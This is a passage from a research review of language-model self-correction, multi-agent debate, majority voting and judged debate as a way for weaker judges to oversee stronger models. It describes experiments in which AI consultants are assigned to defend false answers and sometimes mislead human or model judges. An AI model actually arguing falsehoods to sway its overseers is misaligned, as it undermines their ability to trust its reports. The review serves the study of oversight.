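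They also insist that the generator have the same resources as the critic. If only the critic can use a search engine, the experiment may just show that searching helps.

### Do newer models do better?

These results come from models that are several generations old. Current reasoning models reason at length before they answer and often correct themselves in the process. A separate critique might therefore work better than it did with the older models, or there might be fewer errors left for it to correct.

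Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open models, some of them trained for reasoning. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes/no questions about a passage, in 10 of 28 on school mathematics and in 9 of 26 on puzzles about cause and effect. The change in accuracy follows from a simple formula:

change = (1 − A) × recovery rate − A × harm rate

Here A is the accuracy of the first answers, the recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that revision makes wrong. In mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B fixed 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled 19% of its right ones. Its accuracy still rose by 25.5 points because only 17% of its first answers were right. On the passage questions, Llama-3.1-70B also fixed 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5% of its right ones, but its accuracy fell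 by 1.1 points because 89% of its first answers were already right. Llama-3.1-8B can score well above 17% in school mathematics, so its gain may partly reflect a poor first attempt, as Kamoi and colleagues warned.

Reasoning models also faced this trade-off. Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27 mathematics answers and changed 31 from right to wrong, though a length limit cut off many of its chains of reasoning. On the cause-and-effect puzzles, its score rose by 7.3 points. According to *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), reasoning models gain only marginally from added self-correction because they already do much of it while answering.

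Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found clear gains where a model can check its answer. One of their tasks asks for true/false values that satisfy a logical formula, which are hard to find but easy to test. Self-correction raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on this task from 75.6% to 93.6% without making any correct answers wrong. In a broader reasoning test, revision helped more on tasks whose answers were easier to verify, and did little or nothing for film recommendations.

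The gains were smaller on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions that require knowledge and reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 34.2% to 35.4%. DeepSeek V3.1 improved more, from 13.5% to 20%, but it abandoned 63% of the answers it had first got right, and Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned 77%. This looks more like guessing again than finding errors. The exam uses questions that earlier models had failed, so a model may start at or below chance, where guessing again can raise its score.

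Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, had models write their reasoning in separate steps, find the first faulty step and start again from there. Across eight models and six tests of mathematics, science and common sense, this corrected 10.8% of wrong answers and made 3.9% of right answers wrong. If those rates stayed the same, Zhang's formula implies that revision would raise a model's accuracy if it started below about 73% and lower it if it started above that.

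Samanta and colleagues also compared checks made with the answer hidden and with it visible. Hiding the answer raised the share of wrong answers caught from 55% to 59% and did not change the share of right answers left alone. This gain is modest, but hiding the answer may matter more for a date the model has just written than for a calculation, which it can redo.

Some models fail to correct an error because it is in their own text. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) measures how often models leave an error in their own output that they would fix if a user presented it. This blind-spot rate averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training, according to *Cross-Context Review* (2026), but reasoning models show little or no blind spot. DeepSeek-V3 already had the ability to correct such errors, since adding the word "Wait" after the error raised its accuracy from 0.567 to 0.902, almost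 level with its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1.

*Cross-Context Review* proposes moving the review to a new session, so that the model doesn't treat the draft as its own. The reviewer still reads the draft, so a false date in it can influence the verdict.

The 2023 finding that models can't correct their own reasoning therefore no longer holds as a general rule. Newer models can often correct their reasoning when the answer is checkable, although revision still lowers the scores of many models that start out accurate. There is much less new evidence about recalled facts. Zhang's passage questions test reading, the expert exam tests a mix of knowledge and reasoning, and neither involves counting the false claims in a biography.

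### A critic told to find three flaws

In *Toward Epistemic Stability*, Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) told GPT-5 to name exactly three inaccuracies or missed requirements in its draft, and then revise the draft to address all three. They fixed the number to prevent GPT-5 from simply replying that everything looked good. The revised version won all ten trials, but every trial used the same task, a plan for a software project, and GPT-5 was also the judge.

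A project plan can nearly always include one more useful detail, but a biography may have one error or none. If the year 1923 is the only mistake in the biography of Noether, a critic that must name three flaws will make at least two false objections, perhaps to her birth year and the mention of Göttingen. If the biography is correct, all three objections are false, and the model still has instructions to act on them.

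Milder pressure has a similar effect. Zhang gave 11 models five instructions for revising the same answers to the passage questions, and average accuracy fell with all five. It fell least with a neutral request to double-check. Instructions that encouraged switching added more harmful changes than helpful ones. Stav and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on a word game, where it replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and its score dropped.

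Repeating the critique makes the problem worse. In the experiments by Samanta and colleagues, an answer left the loop once the model approved it or could find no faulty step. Over successive rounds, the models caught more of the wrong answers still in the loop but also rejected more of the right ones. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) likewise found that longer self-correction was associated with lower accuracy in small models. A critic should therefore be allowed to report no errors, and tests of it should include correct answers to measure how many it wrongly criticises.

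### Errors that the model repeats

Checks that rely on the model's own answers are more likely to confirm an error the more firmly the model has learned it. If a model has wrongly learned that Noether emigrated in 1923, it will give that year in the draft, the blind check and all 20 new samples. SelfCheckGPT will then give the sentence a score near 0, which marks it as reliable.

Freeman and colleagues met a similar problem when they accepted an answer once two successive attempts agreed. Two project plans could pass this test while leaving out the same requirement. *SAC3* (2023) is designed to expose errors that a model repeats, by rephrasing the question and also putting it to a second model. Rephrasing helps if the error depends on the wording, and using a second model helps if that model hasn't learned the same error.

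When a model can't correct an error from its own knowledge, the evidence has to come from outside the model. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that keeps the steps of Chain-of-Verification but answers the checking questions from retrieved documents. It searches for more documents when its confidence in an answer is low, and flags for the user any claim it still can't verify.

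## Is a debate between models more accurate than asking one model many times?

A second copy of a model learned from the same text as the first, so it can't replace an outside source such as an encyclopedia. But models generate words partly at random, so two copies may make different mistakes on the same question. In peer debate, the copies discuss their answers to try to exploit these differences. Asking one model many times and taking the most common answer also exploits them, and usually takes less computation.

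### Three copies of ChatGPT

Du, Li and colleagues (2023) describe the usual procedure in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Several copies of a model, called agents, first answer a question separately. Each agent then receives the others' answers and is asked to use them as advice in writing an updated answer. This step can be repeated for any number of rounds, and the agents usually end up agreeing. Most of the experiments used three copies of ChatGPT and two rounds.

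In one of the paper's examples, discussion led three agents to the correct answer when a vote would have tied. Each face of a cube has a positive integer on it, each corner is labelled with the product of the three faces that meet there, and the eight labels add up to 1,001. The agents had to find the sum of the six integers. They first answered 18, 1,001 and 31, but after reading one another's reasoning, all three chose 31, which is correct. The corner labels add up to the product of three sums, one for each pair of opposite faces. Since 1,001 = 7 × 11 × 13, the six integers add up to 7 + 11 + 13. An agent that answered incorrectly can check each step of this argument.

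The cube question comes from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions that Du and colleagues used to test factual accuracy, although some of the questions test reasoning. They also had ChatGPT write short biographies of 524 computer scientists. The scores are percentages.

| Test | One answer | Self-critique | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 66.0 | 68.3 | 73.8 |
| MMLU | 63.9 | 57.7 | 71.1 |

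There were only 100 MMLU questions, so debate's lead over a single answer amounts to about seven questions.

The biography score has a different weakness. ChatGPT judged whether each biography was consistent with a list of facts from Wikipedia, and facts it was uncertain about were left out of the score. An invented prize didn't lower the score if it contradicted nothing on the list. Omitting a doubtful date might not lower it either, and Du and colleagues observed that agents tended to drop facts they disagreed about. Some of the rise from 66.0 to 73.8 may therefore come from agents leaving facts out.

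Du and colleagues did not compare debate with a vote on these factual tests, because the answers were "not easily comparable". That is true of biographies, but MMLU answers are single letters and could have been put to a vote. They did compare the two methods on mathematics, where debate scored 81.8% against the vote's 69.0% in arithmetic, and 85.0% against 81.0% in school mathematics. However, the vote used only three agents' answers, while the debate produced at least twice as many.

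### How much a vote achieves

Suppose three agents answer a yes/no question independently, and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right when all three agents are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If three agents are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time, even though no agent has read another's answer. If the agents always make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 70% of the time.

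Three agents that each answer once and revise twice produce nine answers, so a fair test compares their debate with a vote over nine independent answers. Under the same assumptions, that vote would be right 90.1% of the time. A debate that reached 85% would be much more accurate than a single answer, but less accurate than a vote over the same number of answers.

Real models fall between these extremes. A model might always answer half the questions correctly, always get a fifth of them wrong, and be right two times in three on the rest. Its accuracy is again 70%. Voting helps only with the last group, so three answers raise the total to 72.2% and nine raise it to 75.7%, but no number of answers can raise it past 80%. Voting can also lower accuracy: if a model is right only 40% of the time on a yes/no question, a vote over nine answers is right about 27% of the time.

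When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one only has to be the most common to win a vote. Voting is therefore useful for a question such as the year Emmy Noether emigrated, where 1933 might win with four votes out of nine if the other five are scattered across other years. Voting on a whole biography is much harder, because nine biographies will mention different facts in different words.

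### Comparisons on an equal budget

Self-consistency means asking a model the same question several times independently and taking a vote among its answers. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) compared this method with debate across 23 open models. They followed Du and colleagues' debate procedure, with three agents and three rounds, and matched each debate with nine separate answers from the same model. Each model answered 100 questions per test and wrote biographies of 40 computer scientists. The table gives average percentages.

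| Test | One answer | Debate | Nine separate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| School mathematics | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Common sense | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |
| Biographies (factual precision) | 54.6 | 55.6 | 64.6 |

Debate clearly beat a single answer on three of the first four tests, but it never clearly beat nine separate answers. It lost to them by 2.3 points on common sense, and the differences on the other three tests were too small to distinguish from chance. On the biographies, the most direct test of hallucination, debate gained only one point over a single answer. The nine-point lead of the separate answers there calls for some caution, because a biography has no single answer to vote on and higher precision can come from making fewer claims.

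For the same number of answers, the debates used 3.4 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) as asking one model repeatedly, because every agent had to reread the others' answers in each round. Almost all the benefit came from the first exchange. In teams that mixed different models, accuracy rose from 84.6% before the exchange to 87.2% after it, then stayed flat through five rounds.

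Ferreira and colleagues also found that experiments can underrate debate when transcripts are too long for a model to take in. This happened with some of their models, and the software gave no warning. Debate trailed the vote by 1.8 points overall until they corrected the problem, which brought the two about level. They cite Smit and colleagues (2024) and Zhang and colleagues (2025) for the wider pattern that debate among copies of one model often fails to beat a vote on an equal budget.

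*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) had five agents answer questions from seven tests, then compared an immediate vote on their answers with several forms of debate that started from those answers. Debate therefore used more computation than the vote. With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy was 72.1% for one answer, 73.8% for the best form of debate and 76.9% for the vote. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%.

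The Qwen result depends heavily on arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the form of debate with the best overall average scored 76%. On the other six tests combined, the two are nearly equal, at 73.2% and 73.4%. On the medical exam questions, which are closest to factual recall, debate did slightly better than the vote with Qwen and slightly worse with Llama. When Choi and colleagues gave the Qwen agents roles such as doctor and psychologist, debate reached 84.2% on those questions, against 82.4% for the vote. But roles did not help in general. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiments, assigning eccentric personalities lowered accuracy, and teams with nearly identical personalities did worst.

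The best result for debate comes from Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*. They matched methods by estimated running time instead of by number of answers, and tried many combinations of agents and rounds. Their main test was 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, which Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows:

- one answer: 64.3%
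- a vote over ten answers: 68.7%
- a debate with four agents and two rounds: 70.0%
- mixture-of-agents: 71.4%

In mixture-of-agents, several copies of a model propose answers, other copies read all the proposals and write improved versions, and a final copy combines those versions. Unlike debaters, the copies don't keep the whole earlier exchange in their context.

Debate beat the vote by 1.3 points, but each score has a margin of error of about three points. Wunderlich and colleagues also used the same questions to pick each method's best setting, which probably favours methods with more settings to adjust. They argue that the pattern is convincing because similar set-ups gave similar results. The choice of model mattered much more than the choice of method, since no method raised the smaller Llama 3.1 8B to 53%.

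The result also varies between models. *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* (Tian, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared a two-round debate between three agents with a vote over six answers. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B scored 43.0% with debate and 39.2% with the vote, but a version of the same model specialised for mathematics scored 34.2% with debate and 41.4% with the vote. QwQ-32B, a model trained for reasoning, scored 97.2% in school mathematics with debate and 97.4% with the vote.

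*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate beats voting only slightly on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out. In one of the studies reviewed by *PACE* (2026), multi-agent systems scored on average 4.1 points below a vote over five samples, although the study's method of selecting results put those systems at a disadvantage.

Such results are hard to combine into one figure. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies for *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* and found that a debate involves about a dozen design decisions, which researchers often leave unstated or settle by convention. Still, in fair comparisons, debate and voting usually score within a few points of each other, and either can win. Most of the improvement over a single answer therefore doesn't require discussion. The evidence for this comes mainly from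 multiple-choice questions and mathematics. It also comes from small or older models, partly because the strongest models get so many of these questions right that no method can improve their scores much.

### Why discussion may not help on average

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation that models each agent as an urn of coloured balls. Suppose the urn contains seven white balls for the right answer and three black balls for a wrong one. The agent answers by drawing a ball and putting it back, so it is right 70% of the time. In each round of debate, it reads five answers, including its own, and adds a ball of the matching colour for each.

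If all five agents start with the same urn, an average of 3.5 of the answers will be right. The urn will then contain, on average, 10.5 white balls out of 15, which is still 70%. In general, an agent with a white balls out of A, which reads n answers of which c are right, moves to

p′ = (a + c) ÷ (A + n)

If the agents that an agent reads are on average as likely to be right as it is, the expected value of p′ equals the old value, a ÷ A. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. In a particular debate, five right answers would raise the agent's chance of being right to 80% and two would lower it to 60%, but the rises and falls cancel out on average.

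Debate can make the final vote slightly less accurate. All five agents read the same answers, so their accuracy rises or falls together, and a vote works best when errors are independent. With these numbers, a vote is right 83.7% of the time before the debate and about 82.6% after one round.

Choi and colleagues tested the theory by measuring the average accuracy of the individual agents after each round, and found that it barely changed. But the theorem assumes that an agent only counts answers, so a wrong answer sways it as much as a right one, however bad the reasoning. In the cube example, the agents had an argument to check, and a valid argument ought to persuade more often than an invalid one. The assumption is more realistic for a recalled date, which comes with no argument to check.

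Even when an argument can be checked, debate may not improve accuracy if the agents don't check it. Debate reduced Qwen's accuracy most in arithmetic, where every step could be checked.

Choi and colleagues tested how much debate could gain if correct answers had an advantage by running a version in which an agent could never abandon a correct answer. On formal logic, this raised Qwen's accuracy after five rounds from 50.0% to 68.3%. Because this version needs the reference answer, they also tested a usable substitute that let agents keep any answer that matched the majority. It improved on ordinary debate, but its best average, 76.3%, was slightly below the 76.9% of the immediate vote.

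Reading also uses computation that an agent could use for its own reasoning. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) analyses this trade-off under a fixed token budget. In a debate among n agents whose messages are m tokens long, each agent uses (n − 1) × m tokens to read the others' messages. Under the paper's assumptions, a vote is therefore at least as accurate as a debate, unless reading raises the highest accuracy that an agent could reach with any amount of reasoning. Another agent's answer can raise that limit if it contains something the reader could not have worked out alone. This is less likely when every agent is a copy of the same model with no outside source of information.

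### How agents agree on a wrong answer

Suppose three agents write biographies of Noether. Two write that she emigrated in 1923, and the third writes 1933. The third agent then reads the other two confident biographies and is asked to take them into account. If it changes its date to 1923, the debate has removed the only correct date, and the unanimous result looks more reliable than the original split.

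Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, call this "blind conformity". They argue that asking agents how confident they are won't solve it, because models often report high confidence in wrong reasoning. Tian and colleagues give a real case from a mathematics test, in which an agent started with the right answer, read a wrong one and adopted it. They model the danger by assuming that an agent that reads Nₑ wrong answers is right with probability

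e^(−αNₑ)

where α measures how easily wrong answers mislead it. With α at 0.5, one wrong answer leaves the agent right 61% of the time, and two leave it right 37% of the time. The formula is an assumption and not a measured law. Among other things, it implies that an agent that reads no wrong answers is always right. It does show why Tian and colleagues try to remove suspect answers before the next round, although in their experiments this only sometimes beat a simple vote.

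Agents also correct one another. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiments, they changed wrong answers to right ones more often than the reverse. Debates among copies of one model overturned 42.9% of the wrong majorities in the first round, and teams of different models overturned 63.7%. The mixed teams still scored about one point lower than a vote over nine answers from the same models.

Debate helps least when the agents start out agreeing. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) counted such cases in *Counterfactual Debating with Preset Stances for Hallucination Elimination of LLMs*, using GPT-3.5 on fact-checking and common-sense questions. In more than half of the questions that ordinary debate got wrong, all three agents had started with the same wrong answer. Voting over seven samples had the same problem. In about 40% of its errors, at least six samples gave the same wrong answer.

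Du and colleagues likewise found it very hard to get an agent to change an answer that all the copies shared. They suggest using this resistance as a measure of the model's confidence in a fact. Like SelfCheckGPT's score, this measure would fail for an error that the model has learned firmly. Choi and colleagues cite earlier work in which debates often converged on the majority opinion even when it reflected a common misconception. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) cites Estornell and Liu (2024) for a similar result in debates among similar models. It also cites Wynn and colleagues (2025) among studies of how deference spreads or disagreement disappears as agents talk.

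Qian's own experiment suggests that newer models may have the opposite tendency and rarely change their positions. Groups of two or three agents, including models from the GPT-5.6 family, debated 50 questions about political and social issues. Qian instructed them to be friendly, neutral or hostile in each turn. In friendly turns, between 71% and 96% of replies, depending on the group, reported strong agreement with the previous speaker, compared with 10% to 19% in hostile turns. Yet between 92.2% and 96.6% of final positions matched the initial ones.

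These were opinion questions with no correct answer, and Qian did not measure whether debate made answers more accurate. An agent that keeps its political opinion may still change its answer about a date when it sees a good objection. If agents changed their factual answers just as rarely, a vote after the debate would nearly always give the same result as a vote before it. The experiment also shows that a heated exchange is not evidence that any agent has changed its position.

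### Making the agents defend every answer

Fang and colleagues designed their method, CFMAD, for cases where all the agents would otherwise agree. It does not wait for disagreement to arise. For a claim that is either true or false, it works like this:

1. One agent must explain why the claim is true, and another must explain why it is false, whatever the model would normally answer.
2. A critic tries to persuade each agent that its answer is wrong.
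3. Each agent replies and defends its answer.
4. A further copy of the model, acting as judge, reads both exchanges and chooses an answer.

A model that would write 1923 in every sample would now also have to argue for 1933. The hope is that arguing for a false answer requires invented details, and that these are easier to attack.

The method scored higher than both voting and ordinary debate on every test. The true/false tests are scored by F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms, and the others by accuracy. Both scores range from 0 to 100.

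| Test | Vote | Ordinary debate | CFMAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking, three steps | 63.4 | 64.8 | 67.6 |
| Fact-checking, four steps | 60.4 | 60.7 | 63.6 |
| Yes/no reading questions | 80.3 | 80.2 | 83.7 |
| Reading with common sense | 80.7 | 79.3 | 82.7 |
| Common sense | 77.3 | 77.0 | 79.3 |

The compute budgets are only partly comparable. On a true/false claim, one round of CFMAD takes seven calls to the model, the same as a vote over seven samples, although its calls are longer. On a common-sense question with five options, it takes sixteen calls.

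The attack and defence seem to matter. When Fang and colleagues removed them and gave the judge only the opening arguments, the fact-checking score fell from 68.2 to 60.3 on a sample of 300 claims. Fluent arguments for both sides evidently confused the judge more than they helped. The critic persuaded the agent defending the false answer in over 34% of cases, about ten percentage points more often than it persuaded the agent defending the true one. The urn model leaves out this kind of asymmetry, but the difference is modest, and the critic also persuaded many agents to abandon the true answer.

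CFMAD needs a list of possible answers. A true/false claim has only two, but a biography has no such list. Adam Kalai's birthday alone would require 365 agents, each defending a different date. A developer could split a biography into claims and debate each one as true or false. That would detect doubtful claims, but correcting them would be a separate task.

### Does the gain come from the debate or the evidence?

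If the agents can look things up, one of them may find a fact that the others lack. *Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gave one agent a tool for searching a collection of Wikipedia articles and another a web search. Both agents judged whether evidence supported a claim, refuted it or was insufficient. In each round, they read each other's latest answer, could write a new search query, and answered again with the new documents. If they still disagreed after three rounds, or if their answers scored too low on automatic checks of support and relevance, a judge model decided.

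The table gives the average percentage of correct verdicts by GPT-4o-mini on four sets of claims.

| Set-up | Correct |
|---|---|
| One model, no evidence | 47.0 |
| One model with retrieval | 44.0 |
| Debate, no evidence | 52.9 |
| Debate, documents retrieved once beforehand | 68.0 |
| Tool-MAD | 71.0 |

Accuracy rises most when the debaters receive documents. This comparison is inexact because the systems differ, but Jeong and colleagues also tested Tool-MAD with different tool setups. It averaged 51.8% when neither agent had a tool, about 63% when both had the same one, and 71.0% when each had a different one. The debate procedure was the same throughout, so the 19-point difference between having no tools and having different tools is due to the evidence. Two different sources were also better than one source searched twice, much as a vote is more useful when the voters' errors are independent.

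In this experiment, debate without evidence helped GPT-4o-mini but lowered Llama 3.3 70B's average from 58.4% to 45.9%. Jeong and colleagues note that agents without enough evidence often settled on "not enough information". That may be a reasonable answer from a model with nothing to consult, but it counts as a mistake when the evidence exists.

It is harder to say how much debate adds once the models have the evidence. Jeong and colleagues don't report how accurate a single model is when given the documents from both tools, or how accurate a vote over several such readings is. Their single model with retrieval had only the Wikipedia collection. It scored lower than the same model with no documents, which they attribute to irrelevant or incomplete search results, so beating it is weak evidence that debate helps. On one set of claims, accuracy rose up to the third round and then slipped,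 but each round also brought new documents, so the changes may not be due to debate.

Jeong and colleagues isolated part of the exchange by comparing agents that could revise their searches after reading the opponent's answer with agents that searched for the original claim every time. Revising the searches raised accuracy by 2.5 percentage points on one set of claims, 2 on another, 1 on a third and not at all on the fourth. Each set had 200 claims, so the largest gain amounts to five more correct verdicts.

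## When does a critic help a weaker judge recognise a false answer?

In peer debate, all models have equal standing. In judged debate, a judge decides the outcome and may know less than the debating models. The judge might be a patient reading medical advice, or a small, cheap model that labels thousands of a larger model's answers. A critic could help by pointing out the flaw in a false answer, so that the judge only has to confirm it.

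### One adviser and nobody to reply

To measure what an opponent adds, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and nobody argues back. The judge can often question the consultant. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced the comparison in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, and had the consultant defend the wrong answer half of the time. They meant consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which raters can't tell true answers from false ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position.

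Consultancy can mislead people who are judging factual claims. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19, for example that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the advisers and could cite reference sources. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct first answer, the judge kept that answer only 49.3% of the time.

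However, consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant must defend a false answer half of the time. Rahman and colleagues' counts imply that judges were right in about 84% of sessions when the consultant defended the truth, and in about 37% when it defended a falsehood. If those rates held, a consultant that was right more than about 70% of the time would leave judges more accurate than debate did. Many models are right more often than that on ordinary questions. It is therefore more informative to compare debate with the judge working alone, or with a consultant that defends the answer it would actually give.

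### Stories that the judge couldn't read

Most of the early experiments used reading comprehension questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. The researchers kept one right and one wrong answer to each question. In the first results, from Parrish and colleagues (2022), neither one-turn nor two-turn debates with human debaters significantly improved the judges' accuracy, according to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024).

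Michael and colleagues hid the text from the judge. The debaters, many of them from New York University's debating team, read a science-fiction story and could reveal short excerpts, which the software marked as genuine. Judges saw only about 3.5% of the story in an average debate. Their accuracy was 84% with debate and 74% with consultancy. In 52% of the consultancies where the judge chose the wrong answer, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, whereas an opposing debater would have had a strong reason to quote it.

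Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were 78% accurate with debate and 80% accurate with consultancy. GPT-4 was bad at finding new evidence and at lying. Judges were more accurate when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%).

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported better results with a later model, GPT-4-Turbo. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the researchers kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

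| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| Language model | 48 | 54 | 76 |

These gains are large partly because the judge hasn't read the story. Without it, the judge is close to guessing at random, so almost any genuine excerpt helps. The debater defending the right answer can usually find a supporting line, and the judge knows that the line is real. Debate then improves accuracy by giving the judge evidence, even if neither debater exposes a flaw in the other's argument.

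Khan and colleagues tested this by changing what the debaters could show. Model judges were most accurate when they saw only the quotations. Adding arguments lowered their accuracy, and arguments without quotations lowered it further, because the side with the wrong answer could lie more easily. Giving the debaters extra rounds to answer each other did not help either. Khan and colleagues limit their findings to debates with verified evidence, because a debater could otherwise invent a different story in which its answer was correct.

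Suppose a judge has to decide whether Emmy Noether emigrated in 1923 or 1933, and only the debaters can see her encyclopedia entry. A critic can give the judge the answer by quoting the entry. If the judge can also see the entry, the critic at most saves the judge some reading.

### Giving the judge the same material

Kenton and colleagues tested debate on tasks with and without material hidden from the judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and four models of different strengths played the judge. On three tasks with a hidden article, judges did better with debate than alone, except for the very weak Gemma 7B. But every judge did best when it read the article itself.

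Five other text tasks hid nothing. They covered mathematics, logic, hard science questions, general exam questions and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common misconceptions. Debate again beat consultancy, but its results against the judge working alone were mixed:

- Gemma 7B did worse with debate.
- GPT-3.5 did slightly better.
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference.
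- Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging debates between copies of itself, did worse.

Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges, because Gemma was probably too weak to follow the debates and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. They also suspect that ordinary training prepares models to answer questions but not to judge arguments, so a model trained to judge might do better.

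They then removed the rule that the consultant must be wrong half the time. When the consultant chose its own answer, it was right on 84% of the questions in the five tasks, and judges believed it about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent made judges much better at spotting wrong choices but also made them reject more right ones. Overall accuracy stayed about the same for the strongest judge and fell for the weaker ones.

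Judges can also fail to use a good objection. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had chosen the wrong side. In 11 of them the judge had made a logical error, and the losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument.

### A critic that may agree

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found clearer gains without hiding any information from the judge. They also dropped the rule that one debater must defend a false answer. The generator solves a problem, and a critic, another copy of the same model, says whether it agrees with the solution and why. Both can then make further speeches before a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In the matching form of consultancy, the generator defends its solution without a critic. The debate setup is closer to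 a test of whether a second opinion helps than to the zero-sum contest that Irving and colleagues proposed, because the critic may agree and both sides can win.

The tests covered 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. A program could check every solution, so these results concern correctness in code and logic, not factual accuracy.

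Elasky and colleagues measured the judges by macro-F1, because plain accuracy can flatter a judge that accepts everything. They calculated F1 separately for the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect":

F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". If 74 of 100 solutions are right, a judge that accepts all of them has an accuracy of 74%. Its F1 is 0.85 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is about 0.43.

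Debate improved the judge's macro-F1 in three of the five pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. The table compares debate with consultancy. False acceptances are wrong solutions that the judge approved, shown as a percentage of all its verdicts.

| Generator and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 (points) | False acceptances: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 16.0 → 8.7 |
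| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 18.3 → 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 27.7 → 18.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 13.5 → 13.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 13.3 → 14.9 |

In the three successful pairings, debate cut false acceptances by 7.3 to 10.0 points without making the judge reject more correct solutions. About 26% of Qwen3.5-122B's solutions were wrong, and its judge accepted roughly three in five of these after consultancy and one in three after debate. If the verdicts are used as training rewards, every false acceptance rewards a wrong answer.

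The gains look smaller in plain accuracy. For Qwen3.5-122B, macro-F1 rises by 14.0 points, while accuracy rises from about 80.5% to 87.9%. The gains also depend on the judge's instructions. The original prompt instructed the judge to distrust the generator's defence and work through its own example, which seems to have made the smaller judge reject correct solutions when it had no critic. With a simpler prompt, consultancy improved and debate's lead on this pairing shrank to 7.3 points, which is why the paper gives the range of gains as 7 to 16 points.

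A single critique produced almost all of this benefit. In the successful pairings, judges that saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as those that saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Rebuttals had no measurable benefit. Stopping after the opening also roughly halved the estimated cost for the Claude pairing, from $1.55 to $0.76 per puzzle. A second consultant did not provide the same benefit as the critic. When Elasky and colleagues tested a second consultant on the two Qwen pairings, the judge's macro-F1 did not clearly change in one and fell by 5.6 points in the other.

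### Why three pairings gained and two did not

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps when it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of repeating them.

The critic helped when it was better at checking solutions than the judge was when working from the solution alone. This was true in three of the five pairings, and judges that saw the critic's opinion ended up within three points of its macro-F1. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge or slightly worse, so its opinion did not help. In all five pairings, the critic was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage alone is not enough to improve the judge's performance.

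Replacing a judge with a stronger one shows the same thing. When Qwen3.5-122B judged the code debates instead of Qwen3.5-35B, debate's lead over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. Debate did no worse, but macro-F1 after consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.805 because the stronger judge could find many of the errors by itself.

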